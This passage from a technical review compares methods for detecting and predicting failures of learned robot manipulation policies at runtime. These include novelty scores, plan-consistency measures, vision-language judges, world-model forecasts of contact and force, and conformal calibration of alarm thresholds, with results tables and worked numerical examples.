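*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that uses a related novelty score. One network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained on successful runs to predict those numbers. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar observations, so the prediction error measures novelty.

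Neither score is well suited to detecting the missed grasp. A gripper closing beside a cup looks much like one about to grasp it, so the images stay familiar as the gripper misses. A new tablecloth could raise both scores even if the grasp succeeds.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, also train on successes alone, but they model how the objects move in relation to the robot. A segmentation model outlines the relevant objects in each camera image, and RC-NF samples points from the outlines over 12 time steps. A *normalizing flow*, an invertible network f, maps these points x to a point z in a space where normal runs form a bell curve around a centre μ that belongs to the task. The mapping depends on a condition c, which contains the instruction and the robot's joint angles, gripper state and pose. The anomaly score is the negative of

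log p(x | c) = constant − ½‖z − μ‖² + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or shrinks space. In a one-dimensional example, the distance x between hand and object is normally 3 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The mapping z = (x − 3)/2 turns the distribution of distances into a standard bell curve, and the last term is the same for every x. A distance of 11 cm gives z = 4, so its score is 8 higher than the score at 3 cm.

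Zhou and colleagues trained the flow on 50 demonstrations of each of the ten simulated household tasks in LIBERO-10 and staged three kinds of anomaly in the simulator. They labelled every moment after an anomaly began as abnormal. The table gives the AUROC for RC-NF, FAIL-Detect and GPT-5, a general vision-language model that scored the video once a second.

| Staged anomaly | RC-NF | FAIL-Detect | GPT-5 |
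|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper stays open when it should grasp | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Object slips from the gripper | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Robot moves a book to the wrong compartment | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Of these anomalies, the open gripper is the most similar to the missed grasp. The object stays where it was, so only the relation between hand and object is wrong. When the researchers removed the robot's state from the model, the AUROC for this anomaly fell from 0.93 to 0.63. RC-NF should therefore respond to the missed grasp when the hand rises and the cup stays on the table. The score may well fall again when the hand returns to the cup, because the 12-step window contains no count of earlier attempts.

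The network also has a branch that captures the objects' relative positions by treating all their points as a single shape. Removing this branch lowered the average AUROC from 0.93 to 0.68.

A further test with the book shows why the instruction matters. Zhou and colleagues added successful runs for the other three compartments to the training data, each with its own instruction, which made the wrong compartment a familiar destination. FAIL-Detect's performance fell to chance, because a detector that measures only unfamiliarity cannot flag a familiar motion carried out at the wrong time. RC-NF's performance hardly changed.

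On a real Franka arm, RC-NF responded when someone took a ball out of the gripper or closed the drawer the ball was meant to go in, but the study presents these as demonstrations and doesn't report the number of runs. Each check took about 87 ms, including 50 ms to outline the objects. The method also depends on visible motion, so it may miss a plug jammed behind the rim of its socket, because the tracked points barely move.

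### Disagreement between successive plans

A policy that plans in action chunks often plans the same future moment twice. If it issues 50 actions but carries out only 25 before planning again, the last 25 of the old chunk cover the same time as the first 25 of the new one. Sentinel, from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), checks whether the two agree. The policy generates many possible chunks each time it plans, and the detector compares the two sets over their overlap:

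s = D(actions sampled at time t, actions sampled at time t + k).

D is the *maximum mean discrepancy*. Its square is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. It is close to zero when both sets come from the same distribution. This part of Sentinel is called STAC.

FIPER combines its novelty score with the spread of a single set of samples. For each future step, it sorts the N sampled actions into bins and computes the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples in a bin. It then sums the entropies over the chunk. A step's entropy is 0 if all samples fall into one bin and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. A high value can mean that the policy has no clear plan, but it can also mean that there are two equally good ways around an obstacle.

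Both methods require the policy to generate many plans at each step. Seligmann and colleagues drew 32 samples per step for these baselines, which was too slow for live control, so they evaluated them on recordings. Their own measure, *action chunk consistency*, uses only the plans, or chunks, that the robot generates anyway. For each direction of motion, it divides the average gap between the old and new plans by the range of motion in the new one, then averages the results over the three directions. If the old plan puts the hand at 10, 12 and 14 mm in the next three steps, and the new one puts it at 10, 9 and 8 mm, the average gap is 3 mm and the new plan spans 2 mm, so the score in that direction is 1.5.

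One change of plan is often harmless, so the detector smooths the score, giving 90% of the weight to the previous smoothed value and 10% to the new score, but this delays detection. If the disagreement suddenly rises and stays high, the smoothed score takes seven new chunks to rise halfway to the new level. With a new chunk every 25 steps of 50 ms, that is almost nine seconds, which is far too long when a plug is pressing against its socket.

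None of these measures reliably detects the repeated missed grasp, because the samples are similar to each other and each new chunk continues the last, just as in a successful run. To catch this kind of failure, Sentinel adds a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is making progress.

### Features inside the policy

Seligmann and colleagues combine chunk consistency with a measure taken from inside the VLA. Just before its last layer, the network represents each future action as a list of numbers, or *features*. Their detector compares the features f with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features on the policy's own training data, using the squared *Mahalanobis distance*

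d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

This distance measures each deviation relative to the feature's normal spread. If features vary independently, a deviation of 0.3 adds 9 to d² for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.09 for one with a standard deviation of 1. The detector computes the distance separately for every future action in the chunk and takes the largest. Flow-matching policies start each plan from random noise, and different noise would change the features, so the detector always uses the same noise sample.

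The complete detector, VLA-FAIL, raises an alarm when either measure exceeds its threshold. Preparing it requires the policy's training data but no examples of failure, and took about an hour for one task. At runtime it added 1 to 3 ms to each round of planning.

The researchers tested it on six real tasks, including stacking, drawer and kitchen tasks, using two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, with about 80 runs per policy. The baselines were STAC, FIPER's entropy measure and a detector based on the policy's training loss. The study reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. The table shows the plain average over the 12 combinations of policy and task, and two individual results for π0.5.

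| Detector | Average of 12 | Kitchen, π0.5 | Drawer, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk consistency alone | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| VLA-FAIL (both measures) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Feature distance alone | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Training loss | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| FIPER's entropy | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| STAC | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of chunk consistency and feature distance performs well on nearly all tasks. The averages support this less clearly, because chunk consistency alone does slightly better. The combination's main advantage is that it often detects failures earlier, since the feature distance needs no smoothing. Results also depend heavily on the policy. In a large simulated benchmark, STAC scored 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.45 with π0.5.

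For policies stuck in endless retries, the feature distance tended to detect more failures than chunk consistency, probably because the demonstrations never show a hand rising empty and starting again. But the researchers acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which both features and actions remain consistent, such as when a policy confidently stops or ignores its instruction. It could also miss a failed grasp if the features during the retry match those of an ordinary first attempt.

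### Finding the moment of failure from the outcome alone

Features can also be the input to a classifier trained on both successes and failures, as in *SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025). Usually the only label is whether the episode succeeded, so SAFE applies that label to every step. If a robot carries a cup correctly for 20 seconds and then drops it, the classifier trains on all 20 seconds as examples of failure.

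One version of SAFE gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values through step t to get a score, s(t). Training pushes s(t) towards t in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones, so late steps in every failed run get high scores regardless of when the failure occurred.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same outcome labels to work out when a run went wrong. A small recurrent network reads the VLA's features and outputs a score s between 0 and 1 at each step. The first part of its training loss compares one failed run with one successful run:

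L₁ = max(0, m₁ − highest s in the failed run + highest s in the successful run).

This requires only that some moment of the failed run score well above every moment of the successful one. The successful run's peak might be a brief hesitation from which the robot recovered, so training teaches the network to tolerate such moments. The second part takes the sharpest rise in s as the estimated start of the failure:

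L₂ = max(0, m₂ − average s from the rise onwards + average s before it).

If a failed run has scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and a successful run peaks at 0.3, then with m₁ = 1 the first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training will push the two peaks further apart. The failed run's sharpest rise is at the fourth step. Its average score is 0.13 before that step and 0.75 from there on, a difference of 0.62, so with m₂ = 0.5 the second loss is zero. The sharpest rise means little early in training, so the network first trains for 50 rounds on L₁ alone.

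To check the estimated start of failure, the researchers had GPT-5.2 mark the start in complete videos. Its marks fell, on average, at 0.40 of the episode's length for one policy and 0.48 for another, compared with 0.42 and 0.47 for the estimates. The averages are close, but the marks and estimates could still differ in individual runs. Four human raters accepted 91% of GPT-5.2's marks, but they saw each mark before judging it, which probably made them more lenient.

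On average, the alarms came before the marked start of the failure by 2% to 8% of the episode. Some may have detected early signs of failure, but the thresholds allowed false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs, and at that rate some alarms will precede a failure by chance.

### Transfer to tasks outside the detector's training

Park and colleagues tested Hide-and-Seek with three VLAs in simulation and with π0.5 on a real xArm 6. The real tasks were all pick-and-place, four with cubes and four with toy food and dishes. The policy ran 160 times on each group and failed 62 times with the cubes and 58 times with the food and dishes, all through its own mistakes. On the real robot, they trained the detector on 72 runs of three tasks and tested it on 40 runs of a fourth. In simulation, they trained it on seven tasks and tested it on three new ones.

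The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Random guessing scores 0.50. The first number in each cell is for tasks in the detector's training data, and the second is for new tasks.

| Detector | LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | LIBERO-10, π0 | Real cubes | Real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
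| SAFE, running total | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| FAIL-Detect's density score | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.90 / 0.84 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| STAC | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.49 | not tested | not tested |
| FIPER's entropy | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.61 | not tested | not tested |

Hide-and-Seek has the best result on new tasks in every column, though SAFE beats it on the familiar cube tasks. The real-robot samples are small enough that, if about 15 of the 40 runs on a new task fail, one more missed failure lowers balanced accuracy by 3 points. The real robot's policy had learned each new task from 25 demonstrations, so the tasks were new only to the detector.

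Detecting missed grasps depends heavily on memory. A successful run can include a miss that the robot corrects on the next attempt, and training pushes the score for that miss down. Only repetition then distinguishes the failure, and a network that judges each step separately has no record of earlier attempts. Removing the memory from Hide-and-Seek lowered balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.77 with OpenVLA and from 0.89 to 0.74 with π0. The detector should therefore be able to recognise endless retries if its training data included some and the loop fits within its limited memory.

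### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models can judge from images and the written instruction whether a robot has done its task, for example by checking whether a cup is still on the table. They don't need access to the policy's internals. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters to compare the images before and after each subtask and decide whether the robot had completed it.

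Real failures are scarce, so the researchers created failures from successful runs. In simulation, they altered the robot's actions, for example by leaving the gripper open or closing it just beside the object. For recordings of real robots, they kept the images and changed the instruction, or replaced the final image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. The resulting dataset has more than 36,000 examples, including the successful runs, and some of the failures involve faulty plans rather than faulty execution.

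Guardian improved a real UR5 arm's results in three tasks: boxing food, arranging fruit and stacking cups. The system could retry up to three times when Guardian reported a failure.

| Judge | Successes without disturbance | Successes with disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same model before fine-tuning | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

In the disturbed runs, people moved objects or swapped them for wrong ones. Even a mediocre judge improved results in these runs, because a second attempt helped a great deal. Without disturbances, the untrained judge made results worse, presumably by interrupting work that was going well.

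Guardian's training covers missed grasps, and a correct verdict should catch the failure after the first attempt. But in one of its published errors, the arm failed to grasp a plate and Guardian classified the grasp as successful. A verdict with written reasoning took 4.3 seconds on a data-centre processor, and a version without the reasoning took 0.7 seconds but was slightly less accurate. Both are fast enough to prevent a second attempt at a cup, but too slow to limit the force on a jammed plug.

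*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable such judges are on data from other sources. It gave 13 models the recording and instruction for each of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. Of these attempts, 1,176 were failures, and about three quarters of the failures were not caused deliberately. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.63 for Guardian. Guardian scored 0.85 on failures that its developers' method had generated from a robot dataset also used to train it, but only 0.51 on a large collection of human-controlled runs.

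The 13 models used as judges did worst on assembly with close contact. On 124 such attempts they averaged 0.52 and the best reached 0.60, barely better than guessing. Only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully seated, and the strongest model whose reasoning the researchers could read tended to answer "success" when the images were unclear. Cropping the video to the decisive region raised Gemini's overall average by 2.3 points, but its score on the assembly attempts rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

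Higher scores than these are possible. The panel included GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and stronger general models have since appeared. None of the judges received force or sound data, although four of the sources had recorded one or the other. However, FailBench asks only about finished attempts, which are easier to judge than a run in progress.

Like the force monitor that classifies short windows, a judge that runs continuously has many chances to raise a false alarm. Park and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model check every step and counted a run as failed if any verdict was a failure. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek, and took 2.3 seconds per verdict instead of a millisecond.

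### Should a detector learn from failures?

Seligmann and colleagues argue for training detectors on successes alone. Representative failures take time to collect and can be dangerous, and a detector trained on known failures may not recognise a new kind. A detector that flags departures from success also doesn't need a list of every way a manipulation task might go wrong, which Zhou and colleagues say nobody can write.

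The best counterargument is that, without examples of failure, a detector has no basis for distinguishing harmless novelties, such as a new tablecloth, from dangerous ones, and on a new task almost everything is novel. Park and colleagues cite the Mahalanobis distance, which fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on new tasks with OpenVLA.

The comparison between Hide-and-Seek and the novelty detectors does not settle whether to collect failure data, because Park and colleagues gave the novelty detectors failure data too. Their version of the Mahalanobis score, for example, is the distance to the successes minus the distance to the failures. The comparison is better evidence on how to use failure data. Applying the outcome label to every step, with everything else unchanged, lowered Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy by about 19 points. VLA-FAIL's tests do not settle whether to collect failure data either,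 because neither VLA-FAIL nor any of its baselines used it.

Training on failure data does not guarantee transfer either. A second version of SAFE, with a recurrent network, fell from 0.85 to 0.60 on the new kitchen task. In FailBench, five specialised judges could be compared with the models they were fine-tuned from, and all five performed worse. By contrast, Pacaud and colleagues raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points on three benchmarks by training on a mixture of simulated and real examples, but training on simulated failures alone lowered accuracy on one of those benchmarks from 0.75 to 0.66. The variety of the failures seems to matter as much as their number.

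For picking and placing, collecting failures seems fairly easy. The cube detector's 72 training runs contained roughly 28 failures, if they failed at the same rate as the rest. A policy that fails once in 100 attempts would need about 2,800 runs to produce as many, and 28 jammed plugs could ruin several sockets. Learning from successes therefore makes the most sense for reliable policies in contact-rich tasks. The transfer results from cubes and toy carrots are also least informative for such policies and tasks. A sensible compromise is to start with a detector trained on successes, add a failure classifier as real failures accumulate, and keep the first detector to catch new kinds of failure.

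## Predicting a bad contact before it happens

A detector that responds 30 ms after a plug jams is too late to prevent the jam. Force can then build up faster than the policy can compute a new plan, as in the stiff insertion described earlier. Even a gentle touch can spoil a task if it knocks over a cup or pushes a towel out of reach.

When a policy outputs actions in chunks, a monitor can check the robot's next movements before the robot makes them. At 30 actions per second, a chunk of 50 covers the next 1.7 s. A *world model*, a learned model that predicts what a robot will observe after given actions, can then estimate the outcome of those movements.

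### Running the plan through a world model

An encoder first compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers, z. The world model P predicts the next list from the current one and the first planned action, a. The monitor then feeds each prediction back in together with the next action:

ẑ(t+1) = P(z(t), a(t)), ẑ(t+2) = P(ẑ(t+1), a(t+1)), and so on.

Finally, a classifier turns the predicted state into a probability of failure. As a toy example, let z be a single number, the sideways distance between hand and cup, which is now 12 mm. The plan moves the hand 2 mm closer in each of three steps, so the predicted distance is 6 mm. If the classifier is

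P(fail) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.5z − 2))),

the probability of failure is 0.73. A plan with steps of 4 mm would end at 0 mm, with a probability of 0.12. The scene is the same in both cases, and only the planned actions differ. Real encodings contain hundreds of numbers with no such obvious meaning, but the model doesn't have to produce images of the future, which would take much longer.

### Checking a grasp half a second early

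In *ContactGuard*, Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026) apply this check to grasping. A two-armed robot with three cameras picked up a cup, a box, a pencil and a towel, using a policy that issues action chunks. The researchers trained the world model on recordings without success labels, and trained a linear classifier for each grasp on part of a set of roughly 250 labelled attempts.

At every control step, the monitor scans the chunk for the first command to close the gripper. Once that command is at most 15 frames (0.5 s) away, the monitor encodes the latest images and runs the world model forward 30 steps, to half a second after the planned closure. If the predicted probability of failure exceeds a threshold, the robot aborts with its gripper still open. The computation takes about 22 ms, so a hand approaching at 0.05 m/s would still have more than 2 cm to travel.

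Zheng and colleagues ran the monitor live on 50 attempts at each grasp. After an alarm, the robot paused for 5 s and then continued its plan, which showed whether the grasp would have failed.

| Grasp | Failures that raised an alarm | Good grasps that raised an alarm | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 (recall 0.88) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0.96 |
| Box | 22 of 22 (1.00) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 0.97 |
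| Pencil | 19 of 22 (0.86) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 0.93 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 (0.76) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 0.90 |

The monitor had its highest AUROC on the box but also raised the most false alarms there, probably because the threshold was too low. It aborted a box grasp whenever the predicted probability of failure exceeded 2.2%, compared with 49% for the cup. The researchers had chosen both thresholds on separate data before the live test.

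Nearly half of these attempts failed, so a larger share of the alarms were correct than would be with a policy that fails less often. If a policy failed in 10 of 1,000 cup grasps and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the monitor would catch about 9 of the failures and abort about 79 good grasps. Roughly nine in ten aborts would then be unnecessary.

Zheng and colleagues didn't evaluate the trigger, so their results don't show how often the monitor would fail to run. They also didn't evaluate what the robot should do after an abort, or how many aborted grasps it could go on to complete. The trigger doesn't work for plug insertion, because the gripper is already closed around the plug and no closing command precedes the contact.

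### Forecasting force as well as images

Images and planned motions may not reveal how hard a contact will be, so MAIA, Qiao and colleagues' system for predicting anomalies, forecasts both video and force over the next 50 control steps, or 1.7 s. The researchers started from a pretrained video-prediction model and added the planned actions and recent force readings as inputs. They trained this world model only on normal runs, so that it would learn how each contact should develop. They then froze it and trained a smaller network on its forecasts for both normal and anomalous runs.

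The smaller network estimates two quantities:

y = 1 if any of the next 50 steps is anomalous, and 0 otherwise;

r = the number of anomalous steps among the next 50, divided by 50.

A scrape lasting 5 steps and a jam that starts at step 11 and persists both give y = 1, but r is 0.1 for the scrape and 0.8 for the jam. The estimates of r were off by 0.18 on average for tasks in the training data and by 0.28 for new tasks.

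Qiao and colleagues trained MAIA on 13 of the 18 tasks in CRIA, their labelled dataset, and held out the other five to test it on new tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 0.765 on the 13 familiar tasks. On the new tasks, it was 0.615 without adaptation, 0.710 after adaptation with ten runs of each task, and 0.762 with 25 runs, about the same as on the familiar tasks. SAFE scored 0.495 on the new tasks without adaptation, so it is fairer to compare that score with MAIA's 0.615.

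A monitor can also raise its balanced accuracy by recognising an anomaly that is already under way, because some of the next 50 steps are then anomalous too. A better measure of early warning is the share of anomalies preceded by an alarm that persists until the anomaly begins. This share was below half, at 0.464 on familiar tasks and 0.408 on new ones. It ranged from 0.67 for pressing a rocker switch to 0.27 for opening a microwave door.

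When a sustained warning came, its median lead time was 28 steps (0.93 s) on familiar tasks and 25 steps (0.84 s) on new ones. That is typically long enough for the policy in the earlier example to compute another chunk, which takes it 387 ms.

A monitor can anticipate a larger share of anomalies just by raising alarms more often. Two models that estimate task progress anticipated 32% and 35% of anomalies on familiar tasks, but their balanced accuracy was only 0.51 and 0.52, where chance is 0.5. MAIA did better on both measures.

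### Where force helps, and choosing among eight plans

The researchers also trained a version of MAIA without force readings or force forecasts. In a separate test on the real robot, they used the full version to choose among actions proposed by the policy, π0.5. Each time the policy planned, it generated eight action chunks, and the robot carried out the first 20 actions of the chunk for which MAIA predicted the lowest probability of an anomaly. The policy attempted each of the 18 tasks 30 times with MAIA and 30 times without it.

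In the table, the first number in each balanced-accuracy cell is for familiar tasks and the second is for a new task of the same type.

| Task type | Balanced accuracy without force | Balanced accuracy with force | Success, policy alone | Success, choosing with MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.764 / 0.815 | 0.868 / 0.832 | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Wiping | 0.604 / 0.616 | 0.743 / 0.683 | 46.7% | 66.7% |
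| Pressing | 0.663 / 0.615 | 0.702 / 0.662 | 48.3% | 54.2% |
| Moving along a fixed path | 0.669 / 0.558 | 0.763 / 0.742 | 48.9% | 62.2% |
| Opening doors, lids and drawers | 0.623 / 0.637 | 0.748 / 0.631 | 53.3% | 62.5% |
| All | 0.665 / 0.648 | 0.765 / 0.710 | 52.6% | 61.5% |

Force helps in every category except the new drawer task. The gain is large in wiping, where a cloth can lose contact with the surface while its motion still looks correct.

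Choosing among plans added 48 successes in 540 attempts overall, but none in insertion, where MAIA predicts anomalies best. The policy may have proposed eight plans that were all misaligned in much the same way, leaving MAIA no good one to choose. MAIA also never stopped the robot in this test, even if it predicted trouble for all eight plans.

The study does not compare MAIA with a simpler way of choosing among the eight chunks, such as taking the one closest to their average. It therefore shows that choosing with MAIA helped, but not how much of the improvement depended on forecasting force.

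### Monitoring a whole task with predicted states

ContactGuard checks one moment, but many failures develop over several stages of a task. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model throughout the task. Each time the policy issues a chunk of actions, the model predicts the encoded scene that should follow. A second network computes a failure score from the sequence of predictions so far. The researchers trained this network using only the final outcome of each run.

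Foresight's advantage over other detectors was clearest on the longest tasks. In simulated household tasks that took 8,557 steps on average, it reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for SAFE. On much shorter tabletop tasks, SAFE did slightly better, scoring 0.91 to Foresight's 0.89. On real robots, Foresight scored between 0.79 and 0.93 with four policies and had the best result with three of them. A version without memory scored only 0.50 to 0.59 on the same robots, which again suggests that data from a single moment is often not enough.

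These AUROC figures use the highest score reached during each run, so a failure detected in the last second counts as much as one predicted well in advance. Zhang and colleagues show examples of alarms before the end of a run but don't report how long before the failures the alarms came.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a forecast with a check of the current scene. One network encodes the current images, and its scoring layer estimates the risk of failure. A second network predicts how that encoding will change under the planned actions, and the same layer scores the predicted encoding. Either score can raise an alarm.

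In one evaluation with the policy OpenVLA, 75 of 150 simulated runs failed. Both checks caught 41 of these failures, the forecast alone caught another 17, and the current-scene check alone caught another 4. Neither caught the remaining 13, and together they raised false alarms in 21 of the 75 successful runs. With π0, the current-scene check was more useful, as it alone caught 9 failures and the forecast alone caught 4.

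Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP live on a real robot, with 40 test runs per task. Balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. The system recorded alarms but did not act on them, so the test doesn't show whether the warnings came early enough to save a task.

ReAP is faster than Foresight. Its current-scene check takes about 10 ms, and the forecast adds about 14 ms to the policy's own computation. Liu and colleagues cite 184 ms per check for Foresight, though on different hardware. ReAP evaluates each moment separately, whereas Foresight can use the history of a long task.

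### How much the forecast adds

A monitor could perform well without predicting anything, just by detecting that the scene already looks bad. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by replacing the forecast with simpler inputs. The table shows the AUROC for each input on the same live attempts, and for FAIL-Detect, the novelty detector described earlier.

| Evidence used | Cup | Box | Pencil | Towel |
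|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity (FAIL-Detect) | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Current scene | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Current scene and planned actions, without a forecast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Forecast from ContactGuard | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The forecast clearly helps with the cup and the pencil. For the box and the towel, a classifier applied directly to the planned actions ranks the attempts almost as well as the forecast does. FAIL-Detect does worse than chance on the box, which means its scores tended to mark failed grasps as more familiar than successful ones.

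In a counterfactual test of ContactGuard, the researchers kept the images from successful grasps but replaced the planned actions with those from a failed attempt at the same task. The predicted probability of failure rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the grasp, so ContactGuard responds to the planned actions as well as the images. The researchers didn't run the swapped plans on the robot, so the test doesn't show whether the new predictions were correct.

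ReAP's accuracy also depends on the planned actions. When Liu and colleagues retrained its predictor with every action set to zero, balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.60. It fell to 0.67 when they gave the original predictor actions from another run of the same task. Yet those swapped actions increased the error in the predicted encoding by only about 7%.

That test used OpenVLA, which issues one action at a time, so the predictor predicted only one control step ahead. Some of the benefit may therefore come from what an odd action reveals about the policy, rather than from predicting its consequences. Forecasting further ahead didn't help with π0, where balanced accuracy was 0.83 for both 1-step and 30-step forecasts.

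In contact-rich tasks, knowing the planned actions may help a monitor little unless it also has force readings. When Qiao and colleagues added planned actions to a video-only version of MAIA, its average balanced accuracy on familiar tasks fell from 0.689 to 0.665, although it rose for insertion. The same motion can wipe a board properly or pass just above it, and only the version with force readings could reliably distinguish the two.

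### Errors in unfamiliar contact

The main objection to these monitors is that a world model is likely to make its worst errors in unfamiliar contact, where a warning matters most. A plug half a millimetre off may slide in or catch on the rim, and a model trained to minimise average error may predict something between the two. MAIA's world model is especially vulnerable because its training data contained no anomalous contact.

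In one test of ContactGuard, Zheng and colleagues replaced each plan with its first action, repeated for the whole forecast. That action comes before the command to close the gripper, so the hand would stay open and the grasp could not succeed. The predicted probability of failure rose by 0.87 for one grasp but by only 0.02 for another. The classifier had been trained on attempts in which the gripper closed, so it had no examples of a hand that stays open.

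An inaccurate forecast can still help predict a failure. If the world model makes similar errors before similar failures, a classifier can learn to recognise those errors. This is how MAIA can use a model of normal contact to predict anomalies. ReAP gives further support, because its predictor worked poorly when trained only to match future encodings and improved greatly when failure labels were added. But this approach works only for failures that resemble those in the classifier's training data.

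More varied data should help, and MAIA's improvement with 25 runs of a new task suggests that a modest amount may be enough. However, those runs included anomalies, which are harder to collect for a policy that rarely fails. The variety of behaviour matters too. On real robots, a Foresight detector trained on π0.5 reached an AUROC of 0.94 on another policy, ACT, but one trained on ACT reached only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 often recovers from a missed grasp, and that a detector trained on ACT may mistake this for failure.

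Combining a forecast with a check of the current scene gives some protection, because a wrong forecast can't suppress the alarm from the scene check, but it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar tasks. On three tasks left out of training, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.68, only slightly above the 0.66 of a simple novelty detector, even though Liu and colleagues set the thresholds using successful runs of those tasks.

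The objection therefore rules out relying on a forecast alone for protection in contact-rich tasks. A fast force monitor is still needed for anomalies that arrive without warning. It could also check the forecast by comparing the predicted force with the measured one as soon as contact begins. The plug-insertion system with a human supervisor, described earlier, already raises an alarm when the two differ, but none of the four monitors in this section makes that comparison.

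## Setting alarm thresholds and what their guarantees cover

Many recent monitors of learned policies set their alarm threshold by conformal calibration, which needs only successful runs and puts a stated limit on false alarms. The limit follows from a short counting argument, which also shows what the limit does not cover.

### Ranking a new run among old ones

In *split conformal calibration*, developers set aside n successful runs that played no part in training the detector and give each run one score. They sort the scores and place the threshold at the k-th smallest, where

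k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Here α is the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Now the robot completes one more successful run. Suppose that the n + 1 runs are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Then, ties aside, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, so

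P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Nothing in this argument depends on how good the score is or how its values are distributed.

With n = 19 and a target of 5%, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. A new successful run sets off the alarm only if it scores highest of all 20, a 1 in 20 chance. With 18 runs, k would still be 19, but there is no 19th score, so only a threshold that no score can reach would meet the target. A 1% target needs at least 99 runs. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2022) also give a lower bound of α − 1/(n + 1) on the false-alarm rate, so the threshold is not needlessly high.

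The "+ 1" matters when there are few runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that tracks the objects in a scene, leaves it out and so treats its error level as approximate. With 20 runs and a 5% target, the uncorrected rule picks the 19th score instead of the 20th. Two of the 21 places where a new score can fall are then above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 9.5% instead of 4.8%.

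### From single checks to whole runs

A monitor checks its score many times per run. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a run contains 300 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

Real checks are not independent, because a score that is high now is usually still high a moment later. The true figure could be anywhere between 0.1% and 30%, and a per-check guarantee doesn't narrow that range. *SentryVLA* (2026), which scores a policy's proposed actions, therefore limits its conformal guarantee to a single candidate action rather than a trajectory.

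The remedy is to calibrate on the highest score in each run. A run raises an alarm if and only if its highest score passes the threshold, so the ranking argument applies to whole runs, however strongly the checks within a run depend on each other. Römer and colleagues prove this bound and also examine pairs of detectors. If both must agree before an alarm, as in their detector, FIPER, the bound for one detector still holds. If either can raise the alarm, as in VLA-FAIL, the two false-alarm rates may add up, so two detectors each calibrated to 5% guarantee only a combined rate of at most 10%. Grambow and colleagues' detector has a separate threshold for each of 11 signals. Ten calibration runs would give each signal a bound of 1/11, and the 11 bounds would add up to 100%, which guarantees nothing.

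### Thresholds that follow the contact

A single threshold for the whole run has to tolerate its most turbulent moment. In a plug insertion that moment is usually first contact, and a threshold high enough for it may ignore a collision on the way to the socket. A time-varying band avoids this. Zhang and colleagues use one in Foresight. They compute the mean score μ(t) of successful runs at each step and a typical spread σ(t), then reduce each calibration run to its largest relative deviation:

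R = max over t of (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t).

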